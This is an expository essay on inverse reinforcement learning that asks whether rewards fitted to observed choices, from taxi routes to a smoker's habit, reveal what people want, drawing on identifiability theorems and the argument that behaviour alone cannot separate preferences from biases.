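The usual evidence that a fitted reward is correct is its success in predicting new choices. Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They divided the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Each model had to produce the route of a test trip given only its start and end.

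The maximum-entropy model matched 78.8% of the distance that the drivers covered, against 72.4% for a model that always takes the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest-route model. (Rawat and Rust mistakenly report the share of distance, nearly 80%, as the share of paths predicted correctly.) A reward fitted with Ramachandran and Amir's rule matched 77.7% of the distance, so most of the gain over the fastest-route model came from fitting a reward, and about one percentage point came from using the maximum-entropy rule.

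Barnes and colleagues tested their Google Maps model on a far larger scale, with 10 million trips from dates outside the training data. Their 16 to 24% improvement in "route quality" is a relative rise, over a hand-tuned model, in how often the model's best route is exactly the one the traveller took. The hand-tuned model adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the expected travel time. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, while the fastest route matched 38.9%. The 24% applies to mopeds and scooters in nine metropolitan areas, where exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

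The main objection to the view is that a score of this kind is higher the more closely a model matches what people do, including their mistakes, so a perfect copy of their behaviour would score best. Suppose many Pittsburgh cab drivers kept avoiding a bridge out of habit, years after the roadworks on it had ended. A model that included the habit would match more of their routes than a model of what they were trying to achieve.

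The Google study used trips that people took with the app's navigation running, so some of the agreement between the model and their routes may reflect Google's earlier advice.

Some of the fitted numbers also measure something other than preference. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. In Nottingham, the map marked one road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that road, which corrects the map. The researchers also found errors in the road data at the places in Spokane and Syracuse with the largest adjustments. An adjustment for one stretch of road can't be applied to a road that doesn't exist yet, and the models trained for one region predicted less well in others. Barnes and colleagues concede that, even after careful cleaning of the data, their system will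 learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

The scores also give little evidence about whether the behavioural model is right. With the same form of reward, Ramachandran and Amir's rule reproduced 49.9% of driving routes in the nine areas, maximum entropy 50.1%, and a hybrid of the team's own 50.3%. Each rule describes a different way of planning, yet their scores differ by at most 0.4 percentage points.

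### Forecasting a change

Defenders of the view can reply with harder tests, in which a model fitted under one set of conditions has to forecast choices under another. A copied policy cannot forecast the use of a railway that has not opened, because it has no entry for the train. These tests can also distinguish between rewards that predict the same choices in the old data, such as the traffic-light and travel-time rewards.

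The best-known test of this kind used BART, the rail network that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Before the trains ran, Daniel McFadden's team surveyed commuters and fitted a softmax model to their choices among driving, sharing a car and taking the bus. The model is the one-step version of Rust's, with no later rewards to plan for. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

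Train's report from the time is less flattering. It compares predicted and actual shares twice, first with every way of travelling included and then without the option of walking to a BART station:

| Share of work trips (%) | All options: predicted | All options: actual | No walking to BART: predicted | No walking to BART: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
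| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, on foot to the station | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, by bus or car to the station | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

With all the options included, the model predicted that BART would carry 12.3% of trips, nearly twice the actual 6.8%. It predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to the station, but only four people in the sample did. When Train removed the walking option and those four people, the predicted shares matched the actual ones almost exactly. McFadden's article gives the shares from this second comparison.

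Train attributed the error mainly to a drawback of walking to BART that the measured features missed, and to the planners' simulation, which had made walks to the bus too short. The softmax formula may also have contributed, because it counts similar options separately, as it did with the two paths round a square. But two models without that property still overestimated public transport use by 22% and 35%, compared with 37% for the original.

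McFadden acknowledges that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated how far people would walk. The weights seem to have held up better than the forecast. McCarthy (1982) used separate surveys from before and after BART and found that the coefficients of a pre-BART model still applied afterwards. The model's predictions were generally accurate once it had been updated to reflect BART's presence. So commuters' trade-offs stayed fairly stable, but the team could not have inferred the new train's appeal from choices among cars and buses.

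Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which paid families to keep their children in school, provides a cleaner test. In a randomised experiment, some villages received the payments and others did not. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and family size without using data from after the payments began. According to the working paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, the data came from control families and from treatment families before the experiment, none of whom had received a subsidy.

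A child who attends school gives up a wage, and children's wages differed from village to village. A payment for attendance makes school cheaper in much the same way as a lower wage does, so a model can use the wage differences to forecast the effect of a payment that nobody in its data has received. Todd and Wolpin report that the predicted effects "track the experimental results". The experiment had a control group, so other changes in Mexico over the same years don't confuse the comparison, whereas such changes might confuse the one in the Bay Area.

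Tests like this are rare. Todd and Wolpin (2023) know of only one before their own, from 1985, in which David Wise forecast the effect of a rent subsidy using data from control families alone. In a recent test, Lee, Sudhir and Wang applied adversarial IRL, a direct descendant of maximum-entropy IRL, to readers of serialised fiction behind paywalls. Rawat and Rust report that the model, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted the treatment group's behaviour in a field experiment.

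### What a correct forecast leaves untested

Forecasts like these are good evidence for sense (a), because a reward built on the wrong features would probably have failed. They are much weaker evidence for sense (b), what people would endorse on reflection.

Suppose a gym offers $5 a visit to a member who has been going on 10% of evenings, and earlier price changes have shown that a dollar is worth 0.3 in units of the fitted reward. Her fitted reward for going, relative to staying in, is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. The payment raises it to −0.70, so the model forecasts that she will go on 33% of evenings, and she does. The forecast would have been just as accurate whether the −2.20 came from a settled dislike of exercise or from an impulse to stay in that she later regrets, because a forecast can reveal a bias only if the change in conditions alters that bias.

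In McFadden's example from transport, people are more sensitive to out-of-pocket costs, such as parking charges, than to indirect costs, such as the car's depreciation. A model fitted to their choices would weight a dollar of parking more heavily than a dollar of depreciation, and would forecast parking demand better as a result. An economist who used the same weights to add up people's losses would be treating some of their dollars as worth more than others.

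McFadden nevertheless thinks that simple models of self-interest are often approximately right, because people learn to protect themselves from their own misperceptions. On a map of the Bordeaux wine region, an optical illusion can make one village look closer than another at the same distance, but travellers who have learned to distrust their eyes add up the distances instead. If such rules are common, the fitted reward may be closer to sense (b) than the size of people's raw biases would suggest. This is plausible for mistakes that are easy to notice and correct, but less so for that of the woman with the gym membership, who has noticed hers every Sunday for a year without correcting it.

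These tests do not cover sense (c), what people ought to do. Todd and Wolpin then used their model to look for a better subsidy, and found a payment schedule that would raise average schooling by more at a similar cost. They used the model to predict how parents would respond, but the judgement that children ought to spend more years in school came from outside it.

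## The view that the fitted reward only re-describes behaviour

A critic can accept every forecast in the last section and still deny that the fitted reward is a standard. On this view, the estimator only summarises people's behaviour in fewer numbers, and a summary of behaviour is not a standard for judging it. The critic first cites a guarantee that supporters usually count in the method's favour.

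### As good as the demonstrator, and no better

Because the learner's feature counts match the demonstrator's, Ziebart and colleagues can promise that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator "regardless of the actual reward weights" behind the demonstrations.

But equal performance also means that the learner does no better. The driver in the earlier example takes the motorway on 80% of trips. If the motorway is really five minutes quicker, the driver wastes an average of one minute a trip by sometimes taking another route, and so does the learner. If it is five minutes slower and the driver has misjudged it, both waste an average of four minutes a trip.

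Someone could instead always pick the road with the highest fitted reward, as Google Maps does. That saves the one minute in the first case, but in the second case it increases the wasted time from four minutes to five. The record of choices and the fitted reward are the same in both cases, so neither shows whether the driver's usual choice is the right one.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

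Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a theorem that gives the critic's case its exact form. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. With the environment, the discount factor γ and the temperature λ fixed, define the reward

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

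Under this reward, π is exactly the optimal policy for a soft planner, and v is its soft value.

The proof needs only the soft Bellman equations. Taking logarithms of the softmax policy gives

λ ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

Solving for r gives the formula above with V in place of v, so every reward that produces π has this form. For the converse, choose any v and define r by the formula. Then r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) equals λ ln π(a | s) + v(s), and putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

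λ ln Σ exp((λ ln π(a | s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ ln Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

where the sums run over actions, and the last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value, and the softmax policy for r is π.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards to find, but the policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves |S| numbers free, which are the values of v, one for each state.

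Cao and colleagues also tested this numerically, using 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. They gave the fitting procedure the exact policy and transition probabilities, so a shortage of data could not affect the result. From six different starting points, the procedure found rewards that reproduced the policy's probabilities with errors on the order of one in ten thousand, but the rewards were wrong. The reward has 50 values, one for each pair of state and action, and the policy provides only 40 independent probabilities from which to infer them. A record from one environment therefore cannot determine the reward, though adding a second, sufficiently different environment can supply the missing information.

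### The smoker

The simplest choice is to set v to zero everywhere, which leaves r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s). The reward for an action is then just λ times the logarithm of how often the person takes it in that state. Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator" and note that it fits behaviour perfectly while differing from the true reward.

Take a smoker who lights up nine times in ten when there is a chance to. With λ = 1, lighting up has a reward of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and refraining has a reward of ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. The softmax rule turns these numbers back into 90% and 10%, so the habit is optimal. A soft planner maximises reward plus entropy, and other habits score lower:

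| Share of chances on which the smoker lights up | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 90% | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.20 | 0.69 | −0.51 |
| 0% | −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |

By this measure, a smoker who cuts down by half is worse off, and one who quits is much worse off. For a single repeated choice like this one, the total is always minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new habit from the old, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the smoker scores highest by carrying on as before. Ignoring the entropy and always taking the action with the highest reward doesn't help, because the smoker would then light up every time.

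A contented smoker and one who has been trying to quit for years could both smoke nine times out of ten when they have the chance. If the record covers only their smoking, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assigns them the same rewards, although their standards in sense (b), what they would endorse on reflection, are opposite.

Other choices of v give other explanations of the habit. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that each cigarette carries a one-in-ten chance of permanent illness, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. If v is 0 for health and −20 for illness, smoking while healthy has a reward of 1.69 and refraining has −2.30. This smoker enjoys cigarettes enough to accept the risk. If v is instead +30 for illness, smoking has a reward of −2.81 and refraining still has −2.30, so the smoker dislikes cigarettes but looks forward to being ill. Both explanations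 fit the record of cigarettes equally well, and we reject the second because of what we know about people.

An unrestricted reward would also fit randomly generated probabilities, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the analyst has found a standard, or even that one exists.

Fitting methods can return the trivial reward. Cao and colleagues analyse a version of guided cost learning that allows for random outcomes and has a separate reward for every time step. With enough data and no other restriction, it returns Q − V, up to a constant. By the softmax formula, Q − V equals ln π when λ = 1. The two-step method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* first uses a classifier to estimate ln π. According to a lemma in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, the true ln π already solves the maximum-likelihood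 problem. The method's second step replaces ln π with another reward that fits the same choices equally well.

### Fitting a reward and then training on it

Perhaps a fitted reward adds something to a description of behaviour once someone trains a new agent on it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what that agent would do. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s, a), which is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Two agents with the same occupancy measure have the same policy.

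In their version of maximum causal entropy IRL, the analyst looks for a cost function c, which is a reward with its sign reversed, under which the expert outperforms every other policy. A regulariser ψ(c) penalises cost functions that the analyst considers implausible or wants to exclude. Ho and Ermon prove that IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields the policy π that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

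Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and H is the causal entropy. The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ:

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = the largest value, over all c, of Σ c(s, a)(ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) − ψ(c)

The final problem is to find a policy whose frequencies are close to the expert's, and the regulariser only determines the measure of closeness. That measure is the largest difference in cost between learner and expert that any cost function can give, after subtracting the penalty.

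A constant regulariser allows every cost function equally. If the learner smokes slightly more often than the expert in some state, some cost function penalises smoking in that state, and raising the penalty widens the gap between their expected costs without limit. So ψ* is infinite unless the frequencies match everywhere, and the learner has to copy the expert exactly. The costs are Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints, one for each state and action, just as θ was a set of multipliers on the feature counts.

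If the regulariser allows only costs that are weighted sums of a few features, two behaviours with the same feature counts have the same total cost. The learner then only has to match the expert's feature counts, so the method becomes a form of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows any cost that is negative everywhere, and it adjusts its penalty to the expert's data. The resulting measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is less strict than exact matching and more practical when data are limited, because exact matching would require the learner to avoid every state and action that happened not to occur in the demonstrations.

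Ho and Ermon concluded that an imitator doesn't need to recover a cost function first. On a simulated humanoid, their method, which matches the expert's frequencies directly, performed as well as the expert with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning, which predicts the expert's action in each state, never got above 60% of the expert's performance.

Their theorem is about training in the environment where the expert acted, so it does not cover cases like the damaged four-legged robot that learned to crawl. The claim that the reward adds nothing to the policy is therefore exact only while the environment stays the same.

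### What a restriction buys

Cao and colleagues' theorem also allows a separate reward for every action in every state. But Ziebart and colleagues fitted only 22 weights to a network with 900,000 possible turns, and no setting of those weights can reproduce most of the ways someone might drive through it. Such a model can be wrong, so its success is informative.

The three roads with 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway show how the model can fail. Suppose a driver takes the ten-mile road on 80% of trips and the road with no motorway on the rest. A reward with a single weight on miles can match this driver's average of 8, but it then predicts that 24% of trips will use the five-mile road. Under the model, the chance that 25 trips would all avoid that road is about one in a thousand, so a month of commuting is enough to cast serious doubt on it. If the analyst adds a second feature, such as whether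 the road passes a school, the model has two weights for two independent probabilities. It can then fit almost any pattern, so comparing it with the driver's trips no longer tests it.

Cao and colleagues give a similar test for rewards that depend only on the state. Pick any reference action a₀. A reward of this kind can explain a policy only if some function v satisfies

λ ln(π(a | s)/π(a₀ | s)) = γ Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′)

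for every state and action. With 10 states and 5 actions, that is 40 equations in 10 unknowns, and almost all policies fail. The smoker is an easy case. If one cigarette makes no difference to what happens next, the right side is zero, so the smoker should light up half the time. Nine times in ten rules the model out.

Methods that restrict the reward to weighted sums of features can fail in practice. Ho and Ermon tested two of them on a simulated four-legged robot, and both learned policies that did worse than choosing actions at random. They explain that such a method has to encode the expert's behaviour as one of the permitted cost functions, so it cannot succeed if none of them describes that behaviour well.

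Some restrictions yield a single reward function without making the model easier to refute. For example, fixing the reward for one action at zero in every state removes |S| unknowns and leaves as many unknown rewards as independent action probabilities, so the model still fits every policy. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the fit is perfect.

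The smoker's fitted rewards can depend heavily on which action's reward the analyst sets to zero. Suppose the smoker, once ill, smokes half the time. If the analyst sets the reward for refraining to zero in both health and illness, smoking while healthy is worth 3.65 more than refraining. If the analyst sets the reward for smoking to zero instead, the difference is only 1.92. Both sets of rewards reproduce the smoker's recorded behaviour exactly.

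Restricting a learner to simple rewards can also make it better at its task. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies language models trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. A developer can train the model on the choices directly, or first fit a reward to them and train the model on that. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with exact optimisation and equally flexible rewards and policies, both routes end at the same policy. In the proof, the reward for a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to each successive word, so it has the same form as the smoker's reward. They add that a fitted reward can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices do.

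In their experiments, however, fitting a reward first and then training a policy on it produced better summaries than fitting a policy directly to the same human choices. The best-supported explanation was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The first step finds a simple reward, so the second has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries worked almost as well as one of equal size.

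This is an advantage over a copied policy, and the critic has to concede that a good re-description can be more useful than the original record. But simplicity doesn't distinguish aims from biases. If the raters were biased towards long summaries, a reward for length would capture that bias and still be about as simple as a reward can be.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A restricted reward can also imply that the demonstrator is making a mistake, which a standard should be able to do and the trivial reward never does. Suppose that a driver's trips all over town suggest a reward of −0.5 per minute of travel, but at one junction the driver turns left on 70% of days, although the left turn takes three minutes longer. A reward based only on time predicts a left turn on 18% of days. The additional left turns look like a mistake, perhaps a habit left over from an old job.

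The disagreement disappears if the analyst adds a feature for that junction. The model then fits the 70% exactly by assigning the driver a preference for the left turn worth 2.35, or about 4.7 minutes of travel. What looked like a mistake now counts as a preference only because the analyst added a feature, since the driver's behaviour has not changed.

Analysts choose the features before they fit the reward. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that taxi drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs, among other things. Their 22 features instead count miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes, and turns by direction. The features also leave out the fare, so a driver who took the interstate to increase it would seem to like interstates. At the other extreme, the Google Maps model has adjustments for individual stretches of road, so it could easily record a habit of avoiding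 one bridge as a dislike of that bridge.

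## The view that a standard needs assumptions behaviour cannot supply

A record of trips can't show whether a driver who avoids one bridge dislikes it or is following an old habit. Supporters of the third view conclude that a fitted reward becomes a standard only after someone decides which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. They usually mean a standard in sense (b), what the demonstrator would endorse on reflection.

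In the forum post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer questions. The observer must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even with every practical obstacle removed.

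The table predicts everything the person will do. A helper who wants to do better than the person also needs a model of the person's errors, to know which parts of the behaviour to keep. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Researchers normally choose between models by their accuracy, but they can't choose the error model this way, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person.

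Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they are good enough for tasks like designing a city or running a company.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the problem a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which takes a whole reward function as its input and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if

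p(R) = π

The observer knows π and the environment perfectly, and has to work out p and R. For simplicity, the policy is deterministic.

Consider a smoker who now lights up at every chance, instead of nine times in ten. At least four pairs are compatible with this behaviour:

| Person | Reward for smoking | Reward for refraining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes smoking | 1 | 0 | Takes the best action |
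| Anti-rational, hates smoking | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst action |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
| Addict who wants to stop | −1 | 0 | Takes the best action, except that craving always wins |

A friend who wants to help should leave the first smoker's cigarettes alone and hide the addict's. Hiding them would also suit the anti-rational smoker, but the anti-rational explanation has to apply to everything else the smoker does. It implies that the smoker eats lunch because they hate lunch, and that the friend should hide their lunch too.

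Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Conversely, if a planner can produce π at all, then by definition some reward function makes it do so.

Behaviour therefore rules out some planners but no reward functions. Cao and colleagues' theorem left only one free number per state because it held the planner fixed. If the planner is unknown, every number in the reward function is free.

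### How much a helper can lose

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm from this ignorance by regret, the value a helper loses by following some policy instead of the best one for the person's true reward. They take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an agent that sees only a distorted version of its reward. If any distortion is possible, the agent is in the same position as someone who sees only the behaviour of a person with unknown biases.

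The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Write V_R(π) for the total reward that the helper's policy π collects under R. Its regret under R is max V_R − V_R(π). Under −R, the best policy is the one that was worst before, so the regret is V_R(π) − min V_R. The two regrets add up to

max V_R − min V_R

which is the most that any policy could lose under R. At least one of them must be half of this or more. Choosing the R for which the difference is largest shows that, for every policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

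Suppose the smoker's friend can't tell whether a cigarette is worth 1 or −1, and refraining is worth 0. Handing over every cigarette loses nothing in the first case and 1 per cigarette in the second. Hiding every cigarette loses 1 per cigarette in the first case and nothing in the second. Committing to the wrong explanation therefore loses 1 per cigarette, while tossing a coin each time loses an average of 0.5 in both cases. No plan guarantees a smaller loss than the coin toss.

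*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a more general theorem of this kind, with the loss measured as a share of the attainable reward. In its simplest example, only one of two states gives any reward, and an agent that can move between them doesn't know which. It can do no better than alternate, which loses half the attainable reward.

These are worst-case results that treat every reward function as possible, including ones in which the smoker hates lunch. Someone who thinks most of these functions are absurd can reasonably ask for a prior that gives the absurd ones little weight.

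### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual prior for this purpose is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their main claim is that this preference doesn't identify the right pair either.

They first construct three "degenerate" pairs, which correspond to the first three rows of the table:

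- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's reward multiplied by −1.

All three are easy to build from π. And π is easy to get from any compatible pair, by running p on R. So a program for the simplest compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to become a program for a degenerate one:

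K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the extra instructions. However complicated the smoker's life is, each degenerate pair is at most c more complex than the simplest explanation of it.

The other construction negates both the planner and the reward function. The planner −p treats any reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R), and therefore −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) is compatible with the smoker's behaviour, so is (−p, −R), and it is about as simple. Changing a single instruction turns a program that maximises total reward into one that minimises it. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer a person's real aims to their exact opposite.

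Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so an obvious objection is that the argument does too. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a contrived language, the correct pair could have the one-character program "0". They restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the constructions above take only short programs, and admit that there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

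In ordinary uses of Occam's razor, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because wrong hypotheses eventually make wrong predictions. More data don't help here, because every compatible pair makes the same predictions. If a language favoured the right pair, it would be because its designer had built in that preference.

Adding a penalty for slow programs doesn't remove the problem. The first degenerate pair takes hardly longer to run than π itself. The second looks slow, because its planner has to compute what π would do once for every possible action. But in an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the second and third pairs are nearly as fast as the first if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Penalising only the planner, or only the reward, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be equally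 complex would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in some states and another in the rest.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, but not that the pair a sensible person would choose, such as the one for the addict, is any more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann call this last claim a conjecture and give three informal arguments for it.

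One is that biases are intricate. In experiments, people pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, an effect called anchoring. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a complete policy already includes what people would pay after seeing each number. The pair adds only which part of the price is a mistake, and that addition might be small.

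Another argument for this view is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a rule that extracts preferences from behaviour without agreeing on one. This is weak evidence, because even a simple rule can be hard to find.

The better argument is that judgements of rationality vary even when the behaviour is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If informed observers can divide the same behaviour differently, choosing one division seems to need information that the behaviour doesn't contain. One division could still be much simpler than the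 others, and the people who reject it could be wrong.

The conjecture matters because "among the simplest" is a weak property. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's whole life contains a craving and a wish to stop, because together they explain the cigarettes, the nicotine patches and the packets thrown away on Sunday nights. The degenerate pairs would then be that program with extra instructions added. If those instructions took 20 bits, the prior would favour the addict explanation by about a million to one, and the theorems do not rule out this case.

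A related objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist explains events by laws and starting conditions, and could always propose an empty starting point and a "law" that lists everything that happens. A partial reply is that a physicist who only wants predictions can use any combination of laws and starting conditions that fits, while the smoker's friend has to know which part of an explanation is the reward. But physicists also ask what would have happened from a different start, and the answer depends on how they separate the laws from the starting conditions.

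The reversed pair is a harder problem for a defender of simplicity, because it is about as simple as the original even if the conjecture is false. The short assumption that people are usually better than random at getting what they want excludes it, but behaviour alone can't confirm that assumption. The assumption also doesn't exclude the rational smoker who likes every cigarette.

### Why more data need not help

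If an agent is known to choose optimally, watching it in enough different environments can distinguish rewards that explain its behaviour equally well in a single environment. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that new environments need not reduce the ambiguity between planner and reward.

For example, an experimenter could double the price of cigarettes or move the smoker to an office where smoking is banned. If the smoker then buys half as many, that refutes the explanation that they care only about smoking. It leaves open whether they like both cigarettes and money, or are addicted and a high price gives them time to resist. Each experiment adds entries to the policy, and by the theorem every reward function still has a planner that produces all of them. More environments can help only if something limits how the planner may change between them.

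*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof involving two possible smokers who would leave exactly the same record, although one would want the cigarettes hidden and the other would not. A helper who relies on the record has the same probability q of hiding them in both cases. The helper is right about the first smoker with probability q and about the second with probability at most 1 − q, so in at least one case the helper is wrong at least half the time. This holds for any amount of passive observation, provided the two records remain identical. The proof doesn't imply that learning a person's preferences is impossible in general.

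### The assumption in maximum-entropy IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes in advance that the demonstrator is a soft planner. This assumption rules out the degenerate pairs and leaves only the kind of ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe.

Without assuming the sign of the temperature λ, we cannot tell from the policy whether the reward is r or −r. Negating both r and λ in the soft Bellman equations changes the sign of Q and V, so Q/λ and V/λ stay the same, and so does the softmax policy.

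A negative temperature describes someone who takes worse actions more often, so this is the soft version of the reversed pair. For the earlier smoker who smokes nine times in ten, smoking is worth 2.20 more than refraining at λ = 1 and 2.20 less at λ = −1. Both fits have the same likelihood, so no amount of data could estimate the sign of λ, and the analyst has to supply it.

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more they want it. This seems safe as a generalisation, because people who mostly worked against their own aims would not get far, but the method applies it to every choice. In a repeated choice with no later consequences, it implies that whatever people do most often is what they want most. This is false for an addict who usually smokes but would rather not, and the error can't be detected from a record of the cigarettes smoked.

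Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that it concerns what people want or what counts as approximately rational behaviour, and that observation can't establish it. They connect this to Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is".

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) illustrates how much the behavioural assumption contributes when the observed agent is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall from its best choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can in general find the agent's preferred action in each state and nothing more about its preferences. If the observer assumes the softmax rule instead, the observer can also estimate how much worse the other actions are, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state. Even finding the preferred action requires the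 weaker assumption that the agent learns to do what it prefers.

### People read each other all the time

Most people who saw a smoker tear up a packet, buy another an hour later and curse while lighting up would conclude that the smoker wants to stop. People often manage to infer preferences from behaviour in this way, which is hard to explain if such inference is impossible.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, and that since people reach similar conclusions about one another, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. This reply is reasonably convincing, but it also limits what the theorem implies, because preferences can be known to someone with the right assumptions, and people may already have most of them.

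Asking the smoker doesn't avoid the need for assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour. The smoker might say "I want to quit" sincerely or to please a doctor. In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since many biases affect one more than the other. A craving would influence whether the smoker lights up but might not influence their opinion of it afterwards. Martin accepts that someone would still have to label some of the differences as biases, though perhaps far fewer than if actions were the only evidence.

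In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic case in which an algorithm needs only a few labels, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". An algorithm that learned the categories from these labels could use psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences. Without the labels, it could only treat them as more things that people had written.

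In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and that the brain reuses part of the emotion of disgust in moral judgements about purity. An algorithm might therefore classify every labelled example correctly and still fail on the next one. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which case is true. In a talk the same year, Armstrong hoped that "the first 2%" of the work would be the hardest, but this was a guess because the experiment had not been done.

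### Looking inside the head

A policy does not describe how people reach their decisions, so evidence about brains or reasoning might identify a person's standard when behaviour cannot. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example in which it does.

The same action can be consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has both remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them.

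Alice's reasoning would distinguish the two cases. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read these steps would know what she wanted, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was one. Unlike some programs, a brain doesn't come with such labels.

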